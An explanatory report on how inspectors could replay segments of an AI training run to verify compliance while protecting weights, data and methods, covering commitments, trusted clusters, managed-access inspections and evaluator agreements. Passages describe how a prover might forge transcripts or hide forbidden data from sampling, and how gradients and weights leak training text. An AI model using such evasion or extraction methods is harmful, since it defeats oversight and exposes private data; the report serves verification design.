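# Protecting model weights, training data and training methods when inspectors replay a training run

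## How training replay works and which secrets it touches

Training replay is a proposed method for checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer saves records during training and hands over fingerprints of them. Later, an inspector chooses some stretches of the training, and a computer reruns them from the saved records. The inspector then learns whether the results match the developer's original records. A regulator could use replay to enforce rules on domestic companies, and two governments could use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement. The rules or agreement might limit how much computation goes into a model, what data it learns from, or how well it may score on tests of dangerous abilities.

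Researchers call the developer or state under inspection the *prover* and the party checking it the *verifier*. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how a verifier could use replay to check a dishonest prover, possibly one backed by government hackers. The paper treats the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Repeating a piece of training requires the model, the data and the code, which developers guard closely, and the inspector may work for a rival.

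### What a training run consists of

A neural network computes its output from a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and training is the process that sets them. In one *gradient step* the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, works out for every weight which small change would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. In its simplest form the rule is

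W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(t)

where W(t) stands for the weights after t steps, g(t) for the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each weight) on the current batch, and η for the learning rate. The learning rate is one of the *hyperparameters*, the settings that the developer chooses. A large run strings together thousands or millions of such steps.

Developers mostly use more elaborate update rules. Adam, a common one, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, called the *optimizer state*, and uses them to set the size of each change. Resuming from the middle of a run with the weights but not the optimizer state would produce a different next step from the original. A *checkpoint*, the saved copy from which training can resume, therefore has to hold both, and may take up terabytes.

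Shavit calls the complete record of a run its training transcript. It has three parts: the metadata needed to repeat the run (hyperparameters, code and random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and the series of checkpoints. The final weights follow almost mechanically from the transcript, so a verifier can test the transcript by repeating the computation.

### From checkpoint to verdict

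In a hypothetical run of 100,000 gradient steps, the prover saves a checkpoint at the start and after every 1,000 steps. This divides the run into 100 *segments*, each bounded by two checkpoints.

The prover first has to make a record of the training run that it cannot rewrite later. It does this with a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one weight in a checkpoint changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. The prover hashes its checkpoints, data and settings and gives the verifier only the hashes. Each hash is a *commitment*, because it lets the verifier tell whether a file the prover produces months later is the file it originally hashed.

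A hash conceals a file only from people who cannot guess its contents. In Shavit's procedure, the prover hands over a sequence of hashes of individual training data points, so a verifier with a copy of a web page could hash it and look for a match. Cryptographers usually prevent this by mixing random bits into each item before hashing it and revealing those bits only together with the item.

Shavit suggests that the prover commit to the hyperparameters and data batches when training begins, before it knows what weights the run will produce, so that it cannot tailor a false history to fit them. Shavit acknowledges that it is not obvious how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the training data are generated during the run.

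Even an early commitment shows only that a file has not changed since. The prover could have committed to the history of a harmless run while its chips did something else. Shavit therefore proposes tying the transcript to the chips. Special firmware would interrupt a chip at random moments, copy the portion of the weights in its memory and log a hash of that copy. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in false weights just beforehand. For every logged hash that the verifier finds, the prover would have to supply a transcript that leads to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes another check that needs no change to the chips. Sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computing a data center did, and the declared runs would have to add up to that total.

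In the next step, the *challenge*, the verifier picks a segment, say steps 41,000 to 42,000, and demands that the prover open the commitments for it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original training, so the verifier checks only a selection that the prover could not predict. Shavit took this idea from proof of learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for developers who want to prove that a model is theirs.

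*Replay* proper is then a short piece of ordinary training. A machine loads the checkpoint for step 41,000, applies the next 1,000 batches in their recorded order under the recorded settings, and arrives at its own version of the weights, W′(42,000). It compares them with the committed ones:

‖W(42,000) − W′(42,000)‖ < ε

The left side is the overall distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. For replay to work, a second machine must be able to reproduce the arithmetic to within such a tolerance, because hardware noise makes even two runs of the same steps diverge.

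The output is the *verdict*, ideally only "pass" or "fail". In Shavit's procedure, a fail leads to an investigation, and a prover that refuses to take part draws suspicion, as a company would if it turned away its auditors.

A pass shows only that the opened segments are consistent, and a skilled forger might produce consistent segments without having trained that way. Other researchers have published forgeries that pass the original proof-of-learning check. The treaty setting is harder because the prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the run. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, the *proof of training transcript*. The check must accept an honest transcript with a probability close to one. It must also ensure that no forging method that runs in less than a stated time F can reliably get a transcript accepted if its data or hyperparameters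 differ substantially from the real ones, so a larger F makes cheating less worthwhile.

Nobody had a provably secure protocol of this kind when Shavit wrote, and the paper leaves finding one to future work. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed testing for code and data built to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem. But the prover must commit before it knows which tests it will face, which gives the verifier an advantage. The verifier can collect tests and keep them secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity.

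Replay indicates that the transcript is authentic, but not whether the run obeyed the rules. Further programs check compliance, and might search a random sample of the data for forbidden material or measure the finished model on agreed benchmarks. The inspection therefore involves the finished model as well as checkpoints from the middle of the run.

### Shavit's trusted cluster

Shavit thought provers would probably refuse to hand their transcripts to the verifier, and looked to cryptography for an alternative. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without showing the data, were suited to the task in principle but far too slow for long sequences of gradient steps on models with billions of weights. The paper instead proposes a "trusted cluster", a modest set of chips that both sides trust. The cluster would be large enough to repeat segments of the training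 run and *air-gapped*, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks.

1. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes that it received from the prover earlier.
2. The prover loads the actual files: checkpoints, data batches, hyperparameters and code.
3. The cluster hashes these files and confirms that they match the commitments.
4. It re-executes the chosen segments and compares the results with the committed weights.
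5. It reports that the prover passed or failed, and the verifier never sees the files.

If the transcript passes, the programs that check compliance with the rules can run on the same cluster. A neutral third party could operate the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it jointly if they cannot agree on a third party.

The verifier has to trust that this machine runs the computation correctly and doesn't just report a pass, while the prover has to trust that it can't transmit anything and has no persistent storage that could keep files after the session. Shavit states these properties as conditions the cluster must meet but does not work out how two hostile parties would establish them, which is reasonable for a paper presented as a high-level design with open problems. Still, the confidentiality of the whole scheme depends on them, because the prover has brought its most valuable files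 to a place its rival can also access. If the conditions aren't met, the inspection makes those files easier to steal than they were before.

Shavit concludes that the prover discloses no sensitive information to the verifier. That holds for the raw files if the cluster works, but it is less clear for other information. Under the same procedure, the prover may have to reveal the distances between pairs of checkpoints so that the verifier can decide which segments to challenge. The verifier can learn something about how training went from these distances, though much less than it could from the weights.

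### Three kinds of secret and two opposed fears

Shavit lists model weights, training data and hyperparameters as needing protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists code, weights and training data in the *Summary* of its own verification research. Hyperparameters and code are both *training methods*, as are a developer's engineering tricks and the proportions in which it mixes its data sources. Many writers call these methods algorithmic secrets.

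Model weights, training data and training methods expose a developer in different ways. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on much less powerful hardware than its training required. Training data may be proprietary, and may also contain private information about people who have no part in the inspection. A rival who learns the training methods can apply them to its next model without copying any files. Replaying even one segment uses all three, because the machine must start from a full set of weights, feed it real batches and run the real code. How much an inspector could take, and how valuable it would be, depends on the segment.

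The prover fears theft. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes states worrying that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worrying that competitors will learn the insights on which their lead depends. The verifier fears that the measures against theft will hide cheating. An inspector who may not look at the data cannot notice by eye that a batch looks wrong. If the prover supplies the machine, or the software that seals it, the prover may also have rigged what the machine reports. The verifier has to confirm whatever the prover is allowed to hide by some other means, or take it on trust.

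The verifier also has secrets, as Harack points out. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain knowledge that nobody should spread, and a prover who sees the tests in advance can build a model to pass them, which defeats their purpose. A replay machine running these tests would have to protect them from the prover as carefully as it protects the weights from the verifier.

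Part of this already works at a small scale. Harack reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one organization. This shows that mutual privacy is possible between organizations that want to cooperate, but the demonstration did not replay a training run. The hardware protections behind such arrangements came from the commercial market. Harack considers them good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but warns against relying on them if a state like the United States or China tried hard to break them.

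### Where replay stands in late 2026

Several later proposals build on replay or on a shared machine like Shavit's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have a data center keep a register of what its chips did. The verifier would re-run part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and the prover would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organization RAND, include partial re-execution on physically secured chips in one of six layers of verification, alongside measures such as whistleblower programs and intelligence work. They say that many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested. Harack combines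 commitments with a neutral data center under joint oversight, and refers to "verification computations", a broader term than replay.

No known agreement between states requires any of this. The nearest diplomatic process is the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed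 on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. None of these accounts mentions verifying training runs, by replay or otherwise. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes tariffs as their main unfinished business.

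## What an inspector could learn from one replayed segment

To repeat a segment, a machine needs more than the weights and the optimizer state. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a paper on saving checkpoints of large recommendation models, also includes certain metrics and the position of the data reader. Without that position, a resumed run might train on the same examples twice. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay check for scientists who verify each other's models, in which the trainer also commits the state of any random alterations to the data. The tests used networks with at most 500,000 weights, so the timings don't carry over to large models, but replay would need the same items at any size.

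Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, after swapping in some documents of their own. This stage covers 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 23,852 gradient steps. They started from the saved checkpoint with its optimizer state, followed the official recipe and rebuilt the order of the data from its random seed. They could do this because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published all of these items. A commercial developer would have to supply the same items for an inspection while keeping them secret.

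### Terabytes of weights and kilobytes of settings

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights takes up 2 TB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. Developers who train in this format usually also keep a more precise 32-bit "master" copy, which adds 4 bytes per weight. Adam's two running averages add another 8 bytes per weight, so the full checkpoint needs 14 bytes per weight, or about 14 TB. A segment of 100 steps, with 16 million tokens per step, contains 1.6 billion tokens, or about 6 GB of text.

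The machine also needs the training code, including its *kernels* (the small programs that run on the chips), and the parallelism layout, which is the plan for dividing the model and each batch among the chips. The sizes of the last four items below are rough guesses.

| Item | Size in the example | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | A working copy of the model as it stood at that step |
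| Master weights and Adam's averages | 12 TB | The ability to continue the run from that step without a disturbance |
| Data batches in order | 6 GB | The text itself, the developer's standard for filtering it, and the mixture of sources |
| Training code and kernels | Megabytes | The model's architecture and the engineering that makes training fast |
| Hyperparameters | Kilobytes | Settings that the developer may have found through many expensive trial runs |
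| Parallelism layout | Kilobytes | A tested way to spread a large model over many chips, and a hint of the cluster's size |
| Software versions and chip model | Kilobytes | Little for training, but useful to someone planning a cyberattack |

Opening a single segment exposes the whole model as it stood at that point in training. In a run of 100,000 steps, the example segment contains a thousandth of the training text, but replaying it requires every weight. Each further segment reveals new text, but a rival who already has one late checkpoint gains little from a second. Weights from the first days of a run are nearly worthless, while those from the last days are close to the finished model. The prover can't withhold the late checkpoints, because the verifier chooses the segments.

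The smallest items may be the most valuable. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, but a rival could use a better learning-rate schedule to train later models too. The most important settings would fit on a few printed pages, and an inspector who saw them on a screen could remember some of them. Protections that make it hard to carry away 14 TB of data might not prevent the loss of 4 KB of settings.

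### What the batches reveal about the data mixture

Developers draw their training text from many sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and the proportions strongly affect what the model can do. An inspector who sees the batches can estimate those proportions as a pollster estimates vote shares. If a source makes up a share p of the documents and the inspector sees n documents drawn at random, the standard error of the estimate is

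√( p(1 − p) / n )

At an average of 1,600 tokens per document, the example segment contains a million documents. For a source with a 10% share, the error in the inspector's estimate of that share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000,000) = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points. Showing the inspector fewer documents helps little, because even with only 1,000 the error is still below one percentage point.

This calculation assumes that the inspector can tell the sources apart and that the mixture stays the same throughout the run. Developers often change the mixture between stages, so an inspector learns only the mixture of the stage that the segment comes from. OLMo 2 1B, for example, trained on 4 trillion tokens before a second stage of 50 billion tokens, which Banaei and colleagues repeated and which had its own data mixture.

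Hiding the batches makes the estimate much worse, although the weights still contain some trace of the mixture. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (a short second training on a narrower data set) and blends them in 15 different proportions to imitate the checkpoints in between. At each blend, it measures how strongly sample texts from each candidate source would push the weights towards the final model, assuming that sources with a stronger push had a larger share. Its estimates missed the true shares by an average of 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2, both small language models. Guessing equal shares would have missed by 15.4. The method also requires samples from the source of the real training data, which a secretive developer's rival may not have.

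### What leaks from gradients and weights

A gradient sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct the batch it came from. Researchers study this mainly for *federated learning*, in which several parties train a shared model and send a central server only their gradients, keeping their data at home. For one layer of a language model with weights W, inputs Z and outputs Q = ZW, the gradient of the error L is

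∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Z has one row of numbers for each token in the batch, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of those rows. Let T be the number of tokens and d the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. If T is smaller than d, the sums fill only part of the d-dimensional space, and an attacker can test which words in the vocabulary fall in that part. Once T reaches d, the sums may fill the whole space, in which case the test can't rule out any words.

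*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) turned this test into a search that gradually adjusts trial inputs until they fit. The attack was run on Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion weights, using passages of at most 256 tokens. Its reconstructions scored above 70 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, even with moderate noise added to the gradients. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) focused on batches that mix many texts. With 16 film reviews in one batch on the six-billion-weight model GPT-J-6B, its reconstructions scored 76 for matching word sequences, against 32 for the best earlier attack. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

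These batches are much smaller than a frontier developer's. Li and Li cut their texts to 512 tokens, so their largest batch held at most about 65,000 tokens, while a single step in the trillion-weight example has 16 million. If that model had a width of 20,000, each step would exceed the limit T < d by a factor of 800. Averaging the gradient over so many tokens protects the text. During training, however, each group of chips first computes a gradient for its own part of the batch, which might contain only a few thousand tokens. A debugging log that kept those partial gradients could expose the text to the known attacks. Federated learners can weaken the attacks by adding noise, but this defense doesn't work for replay because noise would alter the result that has to be reproduced.

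Comparing two neighboring checkpoints is a weaker version of the same attack, because their difference combines the gradients of all the steps in between. Hiding the final checkpoint from the replay machine would not prevent the comparison, since the machine calculates its own copy. Li and Li tested a similar case on GPT-2, where the attacker saw only the total change in the weights after several passes over the same data. After ten passes, the reconstructions scored about 95 for word overlap. In a replayed segment of a frontier run, the total change would combine gradients from 1.6 billion tokens, most of which the model trained on only once.

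A rival may not need the original documents if others work almost as well. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the weights before and after fine-tuning to pick substitutes from a large collection of public text. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, training on randomly chosen text gave 65% accuracy and the selected text gave 80%, while the original model reached 88%. This again concerned fine-tuning, where the change in the weights reflects one narrow task. Using a segment of general training to find a useful data set would probably be harder.

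Weights can also contain whole passages of the training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But when given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the entire book. This attack needs no gradients or second checkpoint, and it worked on a far larger model than those in the other experiments. A prover that shows its weights but withholds its batches may therefore still reveal some of its training data.

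*Membership inference* means testing whether a model was trained on a particular document, typically by measuring the probability the model assigns to the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied one of the strongest attacks to models with 10 million to one billion weights. In practical settings, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, so guessing would give 0.5.

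Banaei and colleagues gave the attacker the best possible reference, a twin model trained on the same data without the inserted documents. This raised the AUC to 0.767. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of those the model had seen once. It detected most documents only after the model had seen them between four and eight times.

Whole collections are much easier to detect than single documents. Thirteen pairs, each with a suspected document and a similar unseen one, were enough to detect training on a collection four times out of five. Without the twin, an attacker who had only the checkpoint from before the stage needed 87 pairs. An inspector with both checkpoints of a replayed segment would be in roughly that position. Eighty-seven documents are not many when testing whether a developer used a certain publisher's archive.

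Checkpoints from the middle of a run may reveal more than the model the developer eventually releases. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end of the stage. Replay gives inspectors access to checkpoints from before such effects fade.

### The extra records that exact replay needs

Inspectors can require a replay to match the original run bit for bit, rather than within a tolerance. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A chip splits long sums among many small units, and the order in which it adds the parts (the *reduction order*) depends on the chip model, the software and the batch size.

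Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied this problem for inference, which means running a finished model. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs on NVIDIA chips gave bit-identical results, except for a few models whose kernels added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts how the NVIDIA chips round numbers. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in the most complex part of one layer of a four-billion-weight model.

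Besides the exact weights, the verifier needs the chip model, the parallelism layout, the software versions with any custom kernels, and the batch size at each pass through the model. Most of these stay the same throughout, and the batch size is one whole number per pass, which supports the claim that exact replay requires little disclosure beyond what ordinary replay needs. The claim is plausible for a prover that uses NVIDIA's standard math library, because the order of addition comes from NVIDIA's product. It is less convincing for a developer whose custom kernels are part of its competitive advantage. Cankaya also describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the prover's hardware and software, so an inspector who obtained exact outputs could use them to test guesses about the prover's setup.

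Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, and Cankaya did not test it. It adds a backward pass to compute gradients, which the chips then have to combine. Some common kernels for these steps let many units add to the same number in whatever order they finish, so rounding can differ between runs. Cankaya points out that deterministic alternatives exist and that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But every component has to be deterministic, from the data pipeline to the communication between chips, and a software update to any of them could break the match. Each step also starts from the weights the last one produced, so a single rounding difference carries through the rest of the segment.

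The verifier can check an exact replay against a hash of the final weights. If an exact match isn't possible, the verifier has to accept results within a tolerance. The prover can then disclose less about its chips and software, but it has to load the final weights themselves so that the machine can measure their distance from the replayed weights.

### What the verifier needs for each question

To check whether the prover performed the declared computation, the machine needs everything in the table, but the inspector needs only the verdict.

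Replaying one segment is rarely enough to catch fabrication, though. If a prover fabricated a share s of its segments and the verifier replays k of them at random, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the chance of catching at least one fabrication is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, provided that the prover commits before it can know which segments will be selected. If the prover fabricated 5% of its segments, the verifier would need about 60 replays to reach a 95% chance. In the example, those replays would bring 96 billion tokens, or nearly 400 GB of text, into the replay machine.

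To check a compute limit, the inspector needs to learn much less. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of tokens. If all trillion weights in the example are active, the segment takes about 10²² operations. The inspector can check this total from the model's size, the batch size and the number of steps, while the text, the learning rate and the values of the weights stay hidden. If the model's size is also secret, the machine could do the multiplication. Replay can at most confirm that these numbers are true of the declared run. It can't show that the prover didn't train a second model elsewhere, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task.

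To find out whether the prover used forbidden data, a person or program has to read the text. This search doesn't require weights, hyperparameters or kernels, which are needed only to confirm that the model trained on the text the prover has shown. A random sample can also miss rare material. If one document in a million were forbidden, a segment with a million documents would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. But if the prover put all its forbidden documents into a single segment that the inspectors didn't open, it would probably escape detection.

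The leaks in the weights could help the verifier. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) compares how strongly a checkpoint has memorized the data it was most recently trained on with how it responds to text set aside for validation, using GPT-2 and other models with up to a billion weights. If a checkpoint showed no sign of memorizing the data the prover declared for it, the verifier would have reason to look further. The verifier could also use the test for whole collections to check whether a checkpoint was trained on a forbidden archive, while the batches stay hidden. Banaei and colleagues demonstrated that test on a single model with a billion weights, and it requires documents similar to those in the archive that the verifier knows the model was not trained on.

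## On-site inspection with managed access

Managed access lets inspectors into the site under rules about what they may see, touch and carry away. It is the oldest way to keep them from learning more than the result of the inspection, and it needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centers can often make up for technical methods that are not ready for use.

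Under *managed access*, the host of an inspection may shield secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question but must still help them answer it. Arms control negotiators developed this arrangement for chemical plants and nuclear sites.

### What the treaties let a host hide

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* is the official text of the treaty against developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The OPCW, an organization in The Hague, sends out the inspectors. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Such a site may also hold unrelated military or commercial secrets, so Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex lets the host negotiate how much the inspectors see. The host may:

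- remove sensitive papers from offices
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present
- ask the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings and enter only those ("random selective access")
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

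In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so states have tried these rules only in exercises.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follows a similar rule when looking for undeclared nuclear activity. Article 7 of its Model Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, among other reasons. The agency must still be able to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the US nuclear security agency, lists protecting a state's confidential information among the IAEA's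 obligations. Commercial secrecy mattered to nuclear inspections from the start. The United States offered to accept inspections of its own civilian plants to show that inspections would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official American analysis, calls this offer critical to winning over Germany and Japan.

The chemical treaty also has a Confidentiality Annex, which covers what happens to information after inspectors have it. The U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the annex binds members as fully as the main articles do. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that still achieve the inspection's purpose, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. If information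 leaks, the head of the OPCW investigates and can discipline staff or lift their legal immunity, but the OPCW is not liable for the damage.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let inspectors monitor what left a missile factory but kept them out of the factory itself. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans were looking for the banned SS-20 missile, so they could examine vehicles big enough to carry one and have the plant open as many as eight missile canisters a year. This "portal" inspection worked because a missile is too large to leave unnoticed. A prover could watch the exit of a replay room in the same way, to stop inspectors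 from leaving with its files.

### A replay visit step by step

No agreement contains rules for a replay visit. Suppose two states applied the chemical treaty's approach to the hypothetical run with 100 segments and a trillion weights.

The verifier first gives notice of the visit. A chemical plant could use the warning to clean up, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only twelve hours' notice before a challenge team arrives in the country. A prover that has already handed over its commitments can't rewrite a checkpoint, however long the warning. The verifier could therefore announce the visit weeks ahead, as long as it kept its choice of segments secret until the inspectors arrived. The prover could still claim that a file was lost. The verifier couldn't tell whether a disk had failed or the prover was hiding a forgery, so the rules would have to fail any prover missing more than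 a few files.

Next, the two sides agree on the scope of the inspection, which determines what the prover may withhold. If the inspectors check only whether the run stayed within a compute limit, the prover can withhold its training text, but then the verifier can't tell whether the run used forbidden data.

The prover would also vet the inspectors. Under the chemical treaty, members receive the inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications in advance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They can reject people on that list, but only before they learn that an inspection is coming. A prover might reject anyone who has worked for a competitor. That would remove many of the people able to recognize a suspicious kernel, and a less expert team couldn't rule out tricks it didn't understand.

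Inspectors would give up phones, cameras and laptops at the door. They could keep the commitments on paper, since a SHA-256 hash is only 64 characters long. It is harder to decide whether they may also bring instruments or their own computer, because each side distrusts the other's hardware. If the prover refuses all of the inspectors' equipment, they can't establish that the machine in the room is really doing the calculation and not just displaying the 64 characters they expect.

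The prover's staff would probably operate the keyboard. Chemical inspectors are not allowed to run a plant and instead ask its staff to carry out operations. During a replay, this would keep inspectors from opening other files or planting software. But inspectors who only watch the screen can't be sure that a familiar command does what it normally does. The two sides could agree on the exact commands beforehand, but then inspectors couldn't follow up on anything unexpected.

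Choosing which files to open works like random selective access, except that inspectors choose segments of the training run instead of buildings. If the prover had fabricated 5% of its segments and the rules let inspectors choose only ten, they would have about a 40% chance of catching the fabrication. The machine could open these files without displaying them. If the inspectors have to read some of the text, the rules could limit them to 20 documents. Their estimate of a source's 10% share would then have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, which protects the data mixture fairly well. The limit also makes it hard to find forbidden documents, because if 1% of the documents were forbidden, a sample of 20 would contain at least one only 18% of the time.

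Before the inspectors leave, the prover checks their notes. The chemical treaty requires a signed list of all the documents and samples a team takes away. A prover might allow only handwritten notes and strike out anything about its methods. The team could still report its verdict, but the verifier's experts at home couldn't check the reasoning behind it or find a mistake the team had made.

Some disputes will remain, for example over a file that the prover refuses to open. A challenge inspection team can't force entry. Its final report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, and the member states draw their own conclusions. A replay agreement could similarly allow a verdict of "insufficient access" as well as pass or fail, though the verifier still wouldn't know whether the prover was hiding a violation or a trade secret.

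### Lawsuits and code-review centers

Courts have used rules like these to protect commercial secrets, including in a case involving AI training data. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and the company agreed how the authors' lawyers and experts would inspect the data. OpenAI would provide a secured computer, without internet access, in a room at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a confidentiality agreement, and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them.

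The New York Times and the Daily News, which had sued OpenAI separately, searched its training data on virtual machines that the company set up for them. On November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of these machines. The engineers recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone. The publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and had to redo a week's work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. The arrangement protected the training data but left the publishers' work under the control of the company they were investigating. A similar accident during a replay visit could destroy the evidence that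 a developer had failed the inspection.

Lawyers in patent cases have reviewed secret source code for much longer. The model order of the federal court in Northern California puts the code on an offline computer in a secured room, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. The owner may watch the reviewers to make sure they copy nothing, and the reviewers may request only limited printouts. Because reviewers may remember what they read, the order also bars people who have seen the other side's technical secrets from helping to write patents in the same field for two years after the case ends.

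The weak point in such cases is often a document written afterwards. In Apple's suit against Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers sent the company an expert report without blacking out the terms of Apple's patent licenses. According to a Nokia executive, a Samsung negotiator later told Nokia that he knew the terms of its license with Apple. The judge ordered the law firm to pay Apple's and Nokia's costs in the resulting dispute, but could not undo the disclosure.

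Governments also inspect code before they buy equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a center in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined its products. Huawei paid for the center, and a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later oversaw it. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the center could not confirm that the code it examined matched the code running in British networks. Replay addresses the same problem by having the prover commit to its files early and the inspectors then execute them. Reviewers can also learn too much from the code they inspect. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a contractor for a Russian defense agency examine the source code of ArcSight, security software that the Pentagon used. The company said no code had left the premises,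 but an expert can find a weakness in a program without taking a copy.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators study whether models are dangerous and do not replay training runs, but their contracts show what two leading developers will voluntarily let outsiders see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work with "employee-like access". A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes this access as the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that both companies had first sought significant control over publication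 because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives further details. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of the agreements.

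| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | Company computers, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
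| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that OpenAI holds back for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

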